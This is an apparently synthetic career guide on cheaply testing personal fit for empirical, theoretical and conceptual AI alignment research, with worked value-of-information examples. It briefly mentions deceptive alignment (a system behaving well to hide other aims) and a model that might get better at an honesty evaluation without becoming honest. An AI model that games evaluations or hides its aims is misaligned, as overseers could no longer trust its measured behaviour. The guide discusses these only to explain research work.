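# Cheap tests of personal fit before committing to an alignment research direction

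## Kinds of alignment research and the meaning of fit

AI alignment research is the part of AI safety that aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend and to detect when they do not. Much of it is motivated by the worry that a very capable system with the wrong aims could act against people in ways they could not undo. Researchers work at AI companies, universities, nonprofits and a few government institutes, and they disagree strongly about which approaches will help. Their daily work also varies widely, from training language models and reading graphs to trying to prove theorems or writing essays about how a future system might go wrong.

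A newcomer can spend years on one of these activities before learning that another would have suited them better. A cheap test is an activity lasting from hours to a few months, done mainly to find this out before a longer commitment. People can do several in sequence, starting with the shortest. Designing a test requires some idea of what each kind of work demands and what "fit" means.

### Three kinds of work

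*AI safety technical research*, by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes a spectrum from empirical research, which experiments with current machine learning models, to theoretical research, both mathematical and conceptual. The theoretical end is too broad for someone choosing a career, since a person who loves proofs may be poor at arguing in prose, so it helps to split it into theoretical and conceptual work. Theoretical work proves results, designs algorithms or builds formal frameworks. Conceptual work clarifies problems, arguments and threat models (accounts of how an AI system could come to cause harm), mainly in prose.

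Most of an empirical week goes on code. In *What is it like doing AI safety work*, a collection of interviews with ten researchers, Alex Turner puts an empirical day at about six hours of coding, one of reading and one or two of conversation. Ethan Perez describes whole projects: about a month of brainstorming, one to six months of implementation, then another month for final experiments and a paper. (The interviews are old, one of them from early 2022, and the interviewers warn that they did not pick a random sample and that survivorship bias may colour the picture.)

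A newcomer learns within weeks whether they can get experiments to run, but takes much longer to learn whether they draw the right conclusions. *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez's guide for his collaborators, recommends keeping frequent experiments under about 16 hours, so that a researcher can run one overnight, read the result in the morning and build the next one that day. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) separates crisp tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment, from fuzzy ones, such as deciding what a result implies. Errors in interpretation take longer to find because researchers cannot safely wait to see whether a deployed model takes a misaligned action, which is what they would most like to observe. Instead, they measure stand-ins, such as honesty evaluations, and judge how much those show. If a new training method raises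 a model's honesty score overnight, researchers may not know for a long time whether the model has become more honest or only better at that evaluation.

Of the skills in Perez's guide, getting ideas to work quickly carries 70% of the weight (including 45 percentage points for implementation speed), and driving the project's direction carries 20%. The remaining 10% covers skills such as communication and teamwork. The weights apply to his own highly experimental work on language models, and he varies them by role.

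They may also be going out of date. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built AI agents that propose training methods and test them against ten well-measured failures, such as sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Experienced researchers submitted ideas for seven of the ten, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because each person had up to eight hours and no chance to iterate, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Still, Chen and colleagues use it to suggest a plausible division of labour, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

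MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors for about three months, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years, and to value research taste more. Research taste is the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. A test of coding speed alone would therefore measure a shrinking part of the job.

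Theoretical work produces theorems, algorithms with guaranteed properties, or definitions precise enough to reason with. Ondrej Bajgar, another of the ten interviewees, tries to keep his mornings free of meetings and spends them at a whiteboard, checking every half hour or so that the sub-problem still serves the larger goal. John Wentworth tries out formulas and set-ups in a notebook or on a whiteboard. He estimates that a collaborator who keeps asking for examples and clarifications has made him two to five times as productive at this.

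The author or a colleague can usually find a false step in a proof without running an experiment. A badly chosen definition is harder to catch, because researchers can keep building correct proofs on it. For example, someone might prove that an algorithm never deceives its user, but use a definition of deception that leaves out misleading a person with true statements. Researchers also go through long stretches with nothing to check, and Wentworth lists being stuck on a problem for a long time among the worst parts of the job. The work draws on mathematics and theoretical computer science, skill at turning vague ideas into formal ones, and patience. 80,000 Hours notes that it also offers fewer jobs than empirical work, especially below the level of research lead.

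Conceptual work mostly produces text, such as threat models, critiques of safety plans, and strategies. Justin Shovelain, who runs an AI strategy organisation, told the interviewers that he normally spends one day a week reading, one on grants and paperwork, one or two on discussion, up to a day and a half thinking alone, and half a day thinking with a colleague.

Mistakes in conceptual research can stay hidden longest. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines it as work that can't be checked mainly by experiments or formal methods, so people have to evaluate it by thinking and arguing. He considers the human record at this fairly weak and points to persistent disagreements in philosophy and futurism. Some ideas become testable later. Hypotheses about deceptive alignment (a system behaving well in order to hide other aims) began as theoretical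 discussion, and researchers can now run experiments on them. But someone who has written a threat model may have to decide whether to write another long before the first can be tested.

Carlsmith also classes much formal theory as "conceptual", including attempts to formalise agency, presumably because correct mathematics may still be irrelevant. That grouping makes sense for judging how soon an error shows. But formal theory is worth separating from other conceptual work when judging fit, since one consists of proofs and the other of prose, and a person can be much better at one than the other.

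### Leading and contributing

80,000 Hours distinguishes research leads, who propose projects, manage a team and set its direction, from research contributors, who carry out the research. In empirical work, leads program less and need more research taste and theoretical understanding, while contributors have to be very good software engineers. The vast majority of leads have a PhD, though contributors can grow into the role, and the boundary between the two has blurred at some large labs.

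The difference matters for testing because early projects mostly exercise the skills a contributor needs. Perez says that with junior collaborators he gives more weight to execution, since he often sets the direction himself. A newcomer can therefore do well for months without anyone learning whether they would choose good projects on their own.

Hiring shows the same gap. Based on 31 interviews conducted for MATS in 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues (the first author writes under a username) sort researchers into profiles. "Iterators" are strong empiricists who run many experiments quickly, and CVs and timed programming tests can identify them early. "Connectors" join conceptual thinking to experiments and often found new research agendas. Few interviewees believed that a test could identify Connectors, and the most widely accepted method was extended conversation with several experts, usually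 over weeks. "Amplifiers" know enough to do research but contribute most by managing people and projects. By late 2025, some of the people MATS spoke to found even three-month fellowship projects too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision.

### What personal fit is

80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* defines personal fit as how well a person can expect to perform, if they work at it, compared with the typical person in the field. An earlier version, *Personal fit*, defines it as the ratio of a person's long-term productivity in a job to the average productivity of the others likely to take it. Someone who would produce three useful results in the time those others produce two, on average, has a fit of 1.5. Nobody can measure research output that neatly, but the ratio makes clear that fit is a forecast and a comparison,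 which distinguishes it from three things people easily mistake for it.

One is present skill. "If you work at it" refers to performance after practice, which is why 80,000 Hours advises people to look at their rate of improvement against others with similar experience, more than at their current level. Perez writes in his guide that he was still bad at implementing things quickly about six months into doing research, and speed of implementation is now the criterion he weights most heavily. A coding test at that point would have ranked him low on the skill he became known for.

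Enjoyment is also separate from fit, though relevant to it. People rarely practice something they dislike for years, so 80,000 Hours treats a lack of excitement as a reason to pause, but it also warns that gut-level motivation does not reliably predict success. Early dislike can also fade. Perez told his interviewers that he was at first averse to the software side of projects, possibly because he was insecure about his coding, and that the aversion mostly went away once he dealt with the insecurity.

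The third is the importance of the problem. 80,000 Hours combines importance with fit by multiplying an option's average impact by personal fit to get total impact. If one research direction is worth 10 units to the average researcher and another 6, a person with a fit of 0.8 for the first and 1.5 for the second can expect 8 units from the first and 9 from the second. A test of fit can inform the estimates of 0.8 and 1.5. Doing well on a trial project is no evidence about the 10 and the 6, which come from arguments about AI risk on which experts disagree. EA Forum's *Personal fit* points out that fit measures absolute advantage. When people can coordinate, a group may do better if someone takes a job they fit less well because nobody else can do it.

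A strong programmer who finds choosing experiments boring is a harder case. William Saunders, then at OpenAI, came close to this in his interview. He liked pure coding tasks and generating ideas, but found it less enjoyable to prioritise the ideas and pick what to do next. Such a person is already highly skilled and enjoys half of the work. Their boredom is not a reason to try theory, which involves even more choosing, with less feedback to guide it. It counts mainly against leading a research agenda, and even there it is weak evidence until they have practised choosing, because people often find tedious what they do not yet do well. A useful test would have them choose the next experiment every week for a month or two, with a supervisor judging the choices, to see whether the choices improve and the boredom lifts. If neither happens, contributing to someone else's agenda is the natural role,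 though AI agents are taking over part of it. Frontier AI companies also employ senior engineers to build safety methods into production systems. MATS distinguishes this role from research, and it may suit this person better than any research post.

### Fit with what, exactly

A trial project tests a kind of work on one topic, under one mentor, in one team, and any of these can make the result good or bad. Evidence from finance suggests that the surroundings matter a lot. 80,000 Hours' *Career success* (2020) cites Boris Groysberg's *Chasing Stars*, a book about Wall Street analysts who changed employers, which argues that the match between person and organisation matters more for top performance than most people believe. 80,000 Hours reports that star analysts tended to fall in the industry rankings after moving to another firm, so part of their success had probably come from the team they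 left. Stock analysis is very different from alignment research, but Wentworth's rough estimate of how much a good collaborator helps him also suggests that colleagues matter. If that estimate is even half right, someone who fails at theory alone has learned little about how they would do at it with a partner.

Someone who is an excellent fit for empirical work can still fail at an interpretability project (studying a model's internal workings) if their mentor is absent. A very attentive mentor can also help someone succeed who is a poor fit for working independently. Doing a second project of the same kind with a different mentor can start to show how much of the result was due to the mentor and how much to the person's fit.

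### Three measures of prediction

Researchers who study how well early results predict later ones mostly report one of three numbers. An invented example illustrates all three. Five people take a test, and two years later a supervisor ranks their research. The person who came first on the test ends up fourth, those who came second, third and fourth each move up one place, and the person who came last stays last.

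*Correlation* (written r) measures how closely two sets of results move together. It runs from −1 (a perfect reversal) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (a perfect match). For rankings, we calculate r from how many places each person moved, which here are 3, 1, 1, 1 and 0. The squares add up to 12, so for five people r = 1 − (6 × 12)/(5 × 24) = 0.4. This is about what the best hiring tests achieve against later job performance, according to the reanalysis 80,000 Hours cites. The test in the example put the middle three in the right order but was badly wrong about its top scorer.

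The *share of variance explained* by a single test is the square of its correlation with performance, so an r of 0.4 explains 16%. Variance is the average squared distance of people's results from the mean. Suppose performance scores have a variance of 100, and so a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of 10 points. Predicting each person's score from the test leaves a variance of 84, and the typical error falls from 10 points to about 9.2. Moderate correlations look small on this measure, and they do help only a little in forecasting one person's future. 80,000 Hours also reports a 2014 meta-analysis in which deliberate practice explained about 20% of the variance in fields like sport, chess and music, and 1% in the professions (correlations of roughly 0.45 and 0.1). Other researchers dispute the exact size of the effect.

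*AUC*, short for "area under the curve", applies when the later outcome is a yes or a no. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher test score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If the supervisor's top two count as successes, the successes came second and third on the test and the failures came first, fourth and fifth. The success has the higher test score in four of the six possible pairs of one success and one failure, so the AUC is about 0.67. This is different from the share of people the test classifies correctly, which depends on where someone sets the pass mark. A programme that admitted only the top scorer would have taken a failure and turned away both successes.

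## Planning a test before starting it

For example, a mathematics graduate who can program might have read about alignment for a few months and have the summer free. She expects empirical work to suit her best but suspects she might be better at theory. An afternoon of planning would let her choose a project that might change her mind and decide beforehand what result would do so, rather than accept the first project that turns up and see how it goes.

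### From a ranking to a question

In the 2026 version of its career guide, 80,000 Hours recommends starting by ranking the options by fit, even if the ranking is little more than a guess. Adding a range to each guess helps. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020), a tutorial on choosing which experiment to run next, describes a team who drew a single line when asked how one quantity in their device depended on another. When challenged to say what else the relationship might be, they drew a family of curves. The tutorial advises that an honest range matters more than a correct first guess. For the graduate, a direction that seems slightly behind may be worth testing if that guess is very uncertain, but not if the direction is almost certainly slightly behind.

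Next she lists her uncertainties (80,000 Hours suggests three to six) and picks the one whose answer would most change the ranking. This is often a mundane question, such as whether she would get the job if she applied, or whether it would cover her student loans. She also asks what would rule out her top option or move another above it, as 80,000 Hours suggests, because a test that can only confirm the top option would not change her plan.

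No two-week activity can answer "Am I good at theory?", because the question doesn't specify which kind of theory, compared with whom, or what she would do with the answer. A testable version might be, "If I spend 80 hours trying to formalise one vague notion from a published paper, will a theorist who doesn't know me rank the result above most of what they see from mathematics graduates new to the field? If so, I'll look for a three-month collaboration in theory instead of an empirical one." She could try to define deception in a way that also covers misleading someone with true statements, then look for cases the definition gets wrong. Because fit is about performance after practice, she should also note whether she finds the flaws in her definitions faster in the second week than in the first. Even a very good result wouldn't show whether she can choose problems for herself, but it would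 be enough to decide what to do next.

The activity should be the one that takes the least time and effort while still helping to answer this question, and quick activities often don't help. In a collection of career stories on the EA Forum, the coach Lynette Bye describes testing whether she could write fast enough for journalism by trying to draft a blog post every day for a week. She couldn't, but blogging differs so much from journalism that she learned little about her fit. In hindsight, she would have taken the headline of a short published article, drafted her own version in a day and compared the two, which would have been both quicker and closer to the job.

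When several things could each rule out a direction, the order of the checks matters. Bye passes on researcher Jacob Steinhardt's rule of starting with whatever is most informative per unit of time. Suppose the graduate would rule out theory if no supervisor had funding or if her 80-hour project went badly. There is a 20% chance that no supervisor has funding, which she could find out with two hours of emails, and a 50% chance that the project goes badly. Sending the emails first would save her 16 hours on average, because one time in five she could skip the project, while doing the project first would save her one hour on average, because half the time she could skip the emails.

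She should also set a time limit, with interim dates for reviewing the evidence. Bye spent the year after college doing psychology research as a "test" of whether to go to graduate school. By the end she knew she didn't want to, but had no idea what she wanted instead. She had never decided what to observe, and she regrets not keeping a log of which tasks she enjoyed, where she got praise and whether other labs were like hers.

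### Pass marks written in advance

People read too much into encouraging results, especially ones they hoped for. *My mistakes on the path to impact*, a first-person account on the EA Forum, describes a trial offer that its author received in 2018 from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker. The author thought the offer would mostly end the job search and, even after visa rules prevented the trial, expected it to make a similar job elsewhere easy to find. A trial offer is good evidence that someone is worth trying out, but much weaker evidence about what other employers will do.

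Bye's remedy is to write down each week what she wants to learn, how she will find out, what she expects and how confident she is. While working on one article, she gave herself a 30% chance of finishing a draft within the week and a 70% chance of doing at least two interviews. She did six interviews and no drafting. Without the written forecast, she might have remembered only that the week went well or only that she missed her deadline.

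The graduate can set a pass mark in the same way. Before starting, she writes down the range of results she thinks likely, from poor to excellent, and marks the level above which she would change her plan. The calculation in the section on value below can help her choose that level. She also writes down what would count against theory and what would count as no evidence, such as a week lost to illness or a theorist who never replies.

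Silence is easy to misread in this way. Bye sent a few article pitches to news outlets and heard nothing, but she notes that even established freelancers get a response only about 20% of the time. If responses are independent, an established freelancer who sends three pitches will hear nothing about half the time, so three unanswered pitches are weak evidence about anyone's ability.

A mark for judging progress is easier to defend when one person sets it for one project, with help from someone who has supervised many newcomers, than when it is published for everybody. When Callum Evans was collecting tests of fit for students, someone on the EA Forum asked him for benchmarks of poor, fine and great progress after a given number of hours. He was hesitant because a wrong benchmark could put people off a career they would have suited, and because good progress depends on a person's background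 and how much help they had. 80,000 Hours suggests averaging at least five experts' predictions of a person's chances, since any one prediction can easily be wrong.

She should ask for a score or rank as well as a verdict. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* compares judging from a single success or failure to rating a baseball player's hitting after one turn at bat. A score just below the mark would justify a second attempt far more often than a "no" alone.

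### The ladder of tests

80,000 Hours orders tests of personal fit from shortest to longest and suggests reviewing the ranking of options after each step. The first step is two to five hours of reading, including asking a language model what the jobs are like. Conversations take another two to 20 hours. At the fuller end, these include two hours with someone in the field, two with a friend who can give an outside view, and about 20 on three more people and a book or two. Next comes a project of one to four weeks, followed by a commitment of two to 24 months, such as an internship or graduate study. Someone who does all the reading and every conversation will spend less than 30 hours before starting a project.

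The table keeps these times and adapts the activities to the three kinds of alignment work.

| Step | Empirical | Theoretical | Conceptual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, 2–5 hours | Read a paper that comes with code, and predict what one changed setting would do | Read a paper's main theorem, and work out why it needs each assumption | Read a threat model and a reply to it, and write half a page on where they disagree |
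| Conversations, 2–20 hours | Ask a research lead what separated the newcomers who did well | Spend an hour at a whiteboard with a theorist, and ask how long they were last stuck | Ask a researcher to criticise the half page |
| Project, 1–4 weeks | Reproduce one result, then choose and run one follow-up experiment | Formalise one vague notion, and prove something small or find a counterexample | Write a short critique, and get comments from someone who disagrees |
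| Commitment, 2–24 months | Fellowship, internship or engineering job | Collaboration with a theorist, or a research degree | Fellowship, or funded work with a mentor |

Jonas Hallgren's proposal for a job-testing course describes a first exercise that fits any column. Participants guess how people in the job divide their hours among tasks and rate how much they would enjoy each one. They then see what a real day looks like and revise their ratings. The exercise takes almost no time or money, and it should identify people who picture alignment theory as a series of insights and haven't allowed for the weeks of being stuck.

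Some well-known hiring standards are too demanding for the project step. 80,000 Hours quotes Google DeepMind's safety team as saying they would probably want to interview someone who shared their interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. Three hundred hours is seven or eight weeks of full-time work, so a newcomer who hasn't finished after four weeks has not failed that test. The standard is also several years old, so anyone who uses it now should decide beforehand how much of the code an AI agent may write.

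The ladder jumps from talking to people to working for up to a month. Bye would add a step between them, since she advises reading for an hour before trying the work for a weekend, and trying it for a weekend before starting a month-long project. A weekend is enough to show that someone can't stand debugging. In theory and conceptual work, mistakes take longer to surface, so a good weekend is weaker evidence of fit, and the graduate may need a longer test to learn much.

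### What a test is worth

80,000 Hours' *Career exploration* defines the information value of trying a job as the chance of finding a better path than the current best guess, weighted by how much better it is. A simple model turns this into a number to compare with the cost of the test.

Call the favourite direction A and the rival B. One unit of output is what the graduate expects to produce in one year of A. Let d be how much more she would produce in a year of B than in a year of A. She doesn't know d, but her beliefs about it form a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean m and standard deviation σ. Since A is the favourite, m is zero or below.

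She now takes a test. Let z be her score, measured in standard deviations above the score she expected. If the score also follows a normal curve and has correlation r with d, her best estimate of d after the test is m + sz, where s = rσ is the amount the estimate moves for each standard deviation of score. She should switch to B if this estimate is above zero, that is, when z is greater than −m/s. With any lower score she stays with A, as she would have done anyway, and gains nothing from the test.

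The value of the test is the estimated advantage of B at each score above that mark, weighted by how likely the score is:

gain per year = ∫ (m + sz) φ(z) dz, for z from −m/s upwards

= sφ(m/s) + mΦ(m/s)

Here φ(x) is the height of the standard normal curve at x, and Φ(x) is the area under the curve to the left of x. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* uses the same formula to rank laboratory experiments, with s² as the variance that an experiment removes from the scientist's beliefs.

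Suppose, for illustration, that the graduate expects B to be worth 0.2 less than A per year (m = −0.2) but is very unsure (σ = 1). She has a two-week test with r = 0.33, about the figure for employers' work tests. Then s = 0.33 and m/s is about −0.61, so φ is 0.332 and Φ is 0.272. The gain is 0.33 × 0.332 − 0.2 × 0.272, or about 0.055 of a year's output per year. She has a 27% chance of switching, and when she switches she expects to gain about 0.2 a year. Over ten years the expected gain from the test is 0.55 of a year's output, while the two weeks of work take up about 0.04.

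With r = 0.1, s is 0.1 and m/s is −2. The gain falls to 0.1 × 0.054 − 0.2 × 0.0228, or about 0.0008 a year. The total over ten years is under 0.01, so the test isn't worth the two weeks it takes.

| Correlation of test with d | Score needed to switch | Chance of reaching it | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 standard deviations above expectation | 2% | 0.008 |
| 0.33 | 0.61 above | 27% | 0.55 |
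| 1 (a perfect test) | 0.2 above | 42% | 3.1 |

The second column is the pass mark. For the middle test, the graduate should set it at a result she thinks she has about a one in four chance of beating. For the weak test, she should change the plan only if the result astonishes her.

Ignoring the mark can leave her worse off than skipping the test. Suppose she switches whenever she does better than expected, which happens half the time. With r = 0.33, this cuts the gain from 0.055 to about 0.032 a year. With r = 0.1, it produces a loss of 0.06 a year, or 0.6 over ten years, because weak evidence often leads her to give up a direction that is probably better.

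### How far to trust the number

The calculation's main assumption is that she knows r, but nobody has measured it for a home-made test of alignment theory. Published values also change. Hallgren's proposal relied on an r of 0.54 for work tests, taken from an earlier 80,000 Hours article, but 80,000 Hours now gives 0.33. An r of 0.54 would more than double the ten-year gain in the example, to 1.3.

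The r in the formula also differs from the one employers measure, because it is the test's correlation with the difference between two directions rather than with performance in one. If she is equally unsure about A and B, and the two uncertainties are unrelated, a test that correlates 0.33 with her performance in B correlates only about 0.23 with the difference, which reduces the ten-year gain from 0.55 to 0.25. The gain drops further if the same general ability helps in both directions, since a good score in B should then raise her estimate of A as well. An equally good two-week test of A would solve the first of these problems by bringing the correlation back to 0.33, and would take another 0.04 of a year. This is a good reason to test the favourite too, even when it feels like the safe choice.

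The formula also holds only if a passing score would make her switch. If she would act on a passing score only half the time, the test is worth half as much. Someone who has already signed a lease near an empirical lab, or who would be embarrassed to tell friends about a change of plan, may spend two weeks on a test worth nothing. She can check this before she starts by imagining that she passed and asking herself what she would do the next morning.

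The values of m and σ are guesses too. Halving σ to 0.5, or moving m from −0.2 to −0.5, cuts the ten-year gain to about 0.09, which is still more than the 0.04 for the two weeks of testing, but not by much. The model also assumes that the difference stays constant for ten years, and a shorter horizon shrinks the gain in proportion. It assumes that she can change direction without losing anything, and leaves out the chance that she would discover a bad fit on the job anyway. However, the two weeks are rarely wasted entirely, since a project may produce something useful or teach a skill that she needs in either direction. A gain of 0.55 is far enough above 0.04 to be a fairly safe reason to run the test, but a gain of 0.06 would not be.

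### Several weak tests, or one decisive one

A test that isn't worth doing once may be worth doing several times. Suppose each test with r = 0.1 takes one week, which loses about 0.02. One test gains less than 0.01 over ten years, but averaging four with independent errors raises the correlation to about 0.2 and the gain to 0.16, for a total loss of 0.08. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* describes this pattern as an S-curve, which appears when single experiments are noisy. The first experiment adds little, the next few add more, and then returns diminish. The gain from averaging depends heavily on the errors being independent, and four small projects on one topic under one mentor share whatever that mentor and topic did to the results.

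The same effect limits how many directions a person should test. Frazier and Powell (2010) point out in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information* that someone choosing among many identical-looking options often does better to ignore some of them completely than to spread a testing budget evenly. Bye's advice to begin with at least three options, and ideally ten or more, is compatible with this if each of the ten gets only an hour of reading, which can reveal an outright obstacle, and only two or three get projects. Someone with eight weeks would usually do better with four two-week projects in two directions than with one week in each of eight.

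It also helps to choose tests that can produce a decisive result, even if they rarely do. Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in a 1984 paper that the first small amount of information can be worth nothing, because it is too little to change anyone's choice. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, shows that even a small amount has value if it arrives in its most useful form, but almost never does in its least useful form.

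Suppose the graduate thinks there is a 30% chance that theory suits her better, and would switch if that rose above 50%. One test always moves her estimate to either 20% or 40%, so it is useless for this decision because it can't change her choice. A second test has a 1 in 20 chance of moving her estimate to 70%, and otherwise lowers it to about 28%. The second test is slightly less informative, measured by the average squared change in her belief, but it could lead her to switch.

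Spending a week on an open theory problem is roughly a test of the second sort. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that was hiring theorists as of 2023, listed creativity among its criteria and gave ideas for solving open problems as an example. Most newcomers will get nowhere in a week, so they should lower their estimate of their fit only slightly if they fail. A good new idea would justify raising it a lot.

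### When to stop

80,000 Hours recommends stopping when the best guess stops changing or when the time set aside for the decision runs out. That time should depend on how hard the decision is to reverse. Months of investigation can make sense before starting medical school, but far less is needed before taking a job that a person can leave.

The rule replaces a more natural one, testing until the answer feels certain. 80,000 Hours' *How much should you research your career?* describes its writer spending years deciding between writing, building an organisation and other work, while rarely feeling more than 60% confident in any of them. In the model, a person who is only 51% sure and has no test left that could change her mind gains nothing by waiting, and loses about 0.08 of a year's output for every month of delay.

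The rule does worse when the tests so far have been weak. In the example with r = 0.33, the graduate has a 73% chance of keeping her favourite after one test, so an unchanged guess is the most likely outcome even when testing is very worthwhile. If her score is exactly what she expected, her estimate stays at −0.2 and her probability that B is better hardly moves from 42%. A second test of the same quality, with a different mentor and topic, would still be worth about 0.44 over ten years, more than ten times what she would give up to run it. If she took "my best guess hasn't changed" as a signal to stop, she would stop far too early. So would someone whose guess has been stable for months because they have only been thinking about it.

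*How much career exploration is enough?* gives a more careful version. Bye keeps a spreadsheet with a probability for each option, updates it weekly, and commits after several weeks in which no new information has changed the numbers, provided she isn't expecting any soon. That condition fixes most of the problem, as long as "expecting" includes tests she could still arrange. Before stopping, the graduate should name the best test she could still run, estimate the chance it would change her choice, and stop only if the likely gain isn't worth the time and money it would take.

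The time budget is for people whose rankings change with every conversation, who would never stop under the first half of the rule. If the fifth conversation changes someone's ranking as much as the first did, they are probably overreacting to each one, and a sixth is unlikely to settle the ranking. When the time runs out, they should go with their current favourite for a fixed period. Bye suggests reconsidering about once a year, and investigating again only if something new might make another option much better.

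## Short projects in empirical machine learning

The graduate prefers empirical work, which is easy to try at home. Anyone can download a small open model (one whose weights are public), run it on a rented graphics processor, and often get a result within minutes. But because an AI agent can now write most of the code, it is hard to find a project whose outcome depends on whether she is good at research.

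### Three sizes of project

The smallest useful project takes 10 to 20 hours and addresses one narrow question about an open model. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, uses a task of this size to select people for his MATS stream. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, he asks applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and to send him a write-up. When a reader of his *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025) asked how long to compare research agendas before starting on one, Nanda replied that he would expect a weekend project to teach someone much more about whether they want to do this work than reading papers. He made an exception for people who mainly want to know which agenda matters most, since trying the work helps less with that.

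Nanda sorts research skills by how quickly they give feedback. Feedback comes within minutes or hours for writing and debugging an experiment, weeks for choosing which experiment to run next, and months for coming up with good research ideas. After 20 hours, the graduate will know whether she can run an experiment that produces a numerical answer to a question and whether she enjoys the work, but she will have had only a few chances to see how well she chooses experiments.

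She may also need some preparation. Nanda allows up to a month of full-time work for the basics, much of it on ARENA, a set of coding tutorials in which people build a language model's core components and practise common interpretability techniques. A month is a long time to prepare for a 20-hour test, though the tutorials are a sensible way to start learning the field. *So you want to work on technical AI safety*, by a research lead at the organisation Timaeus, argues that people overestimate how much they need to study first, and that starting a project shows them what they need to learn. The graduate could pick a question she can answer by varying prompts and counting replies, which needs no knowledge of a model's internals. ARENA's exercises alone wouldn't be a good test of fit, because someone else has already chosen the questions and methods.

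In a medium-sized project, which takes 40 to 60 hours, a newcomer reproduces one figure from a recent paper and adds one variation. Nanda suggests several papers, including one reporting that a single direction in a model's internal activations controls whether it refuses requests. Repeating that analysis on a newer model is fairly easy because the newcomer can reuse the paper's data, but looking for a similar direction for another concept is harder. Nanda advises against starting with papers that need a lot of computing power or very technical methods.

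The reproduction and the variation test different things. In *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022), Charlie Rogers-Smith compares reproduction to implementing a new algorithm with training wheels, because the person already knows that the method works and what good performance looks like. If the graduate's figure doesn't match the published one, she knows there is an error to find, usually in her own code. The variation has no published result to check against. She has to decide what is worth changing, predict what will happen, and explain why a researcher would care about either outcome. If the reproduction takes too long, she should reproduce a simpler figure and keep the variation, since it is the only part where she makes the choices.

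A full reproduction rebuilds all of a paper's main results and can take several hundred hours. It tests stamina and the ability to keep a large body of code working. But the question, data and experiments come from the paper, so a newcomer could spend 300 hours on the reproduction and learn less about their research taste than from 20 hours on a question of their own.

Reproducing a paper is also a slow way to learn about fit. Suppose the graduate has the same beliefs as in the earlier example, a 20-hour project correlates 0.2 with the difference between her two directions, and a 300-hour reproduction correlates 0.4. Both correlations are guesses. Four small projects with independent errors would together reach a correlation of about 0.38. They would gain her about 0.71 of a year's output over ten years and take 0.04 of a year, while the reproduction would gain her 0.79 and take 0.15. The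 small projects come out slightly ahead, with a net gain of about 0.67 against 0.64. She could also stop after the first or second if the answer were already clear.

The Timaeus research lead instead recommends implementing a paper first, then trying an open problem that looks like a weekend's work (and will probably take longer). That order suits someone still learning to build models. The graduate can already program and mainly wants to know whether to continue, so she should start with the small open question.

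### The older hiring benchmarks

For years, newcomers measured themselves against two standards from employers. One was the Google DeepMind safety team's few-hundred-hour reproduction test for research engineers, mentioned earlier. The other came from Andy Jones of Anthropic, who asked whether someone given a few weeks could add a feature to one of the big machine learning libraries, or repair a serious bug there. 80,000 Hours quotes a version that specifies a complex feature or a very serious bug.

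Rogers-Smith warns that the Anthropic test described someone Anthropic would hire immediately and expect to contribute in their first week, and that it couldn't show whether a person might become that good. A newcomer who failed it learned about their present skill rather than their fit. He also quotes a staff member at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, as saying that anyone able to implement a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) should probably already be talking to Redwood.

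All three standards relied on engineering skill being scarce and hard to fake. In 2022, a working reproduction was good evidence that the applicant could write and debug the code, because there were few other ways to produce one. Today an agent can draft a basic transformer in one session, and a full reproduction is much easier than it was.

Nanda's more recent guide doesn't set a number of hours. He considers a public record of finished research projects the best evidence a candidate can offer. If the record is good enough, he thinks interviewers may only need to check for red flags and confirm that the person can write code and run experiments. He also looks for research taste, well-designed experiments and scepticism about one's own results.

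Employers still care about engineering, though. Nanda says weak engineering is one of the most common reasons his team turns down otherwise promising researchers. He means being able to navigate a large codebase and write code that others can maintain, which he expects to be much harder to automate than quick experimental scripts. A 20-hour project barely tests these skills. Someone aiming for an engineering role at a large lab could still learn a lot from the old Anthropic test by making a real change to a major library, checking that they can defend every line without an agent's help, and seeing whether the library's maintainers accept it.

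### What coding agents change

The best evidence on what agents can and can't do in a research project comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect shifts in the data given to a model for tables. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model usage and additional computing credits. The researchers who had written the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

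The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The researchers patched a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but nobody helped with the research code. Before the runs, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve.

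Both papers failed anyway, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents then rejected those hypotheses using small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent dropped six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no detector of the kind it had been asked to build could work. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats. Neither started again, although both had more than half of their model budget left at the end.

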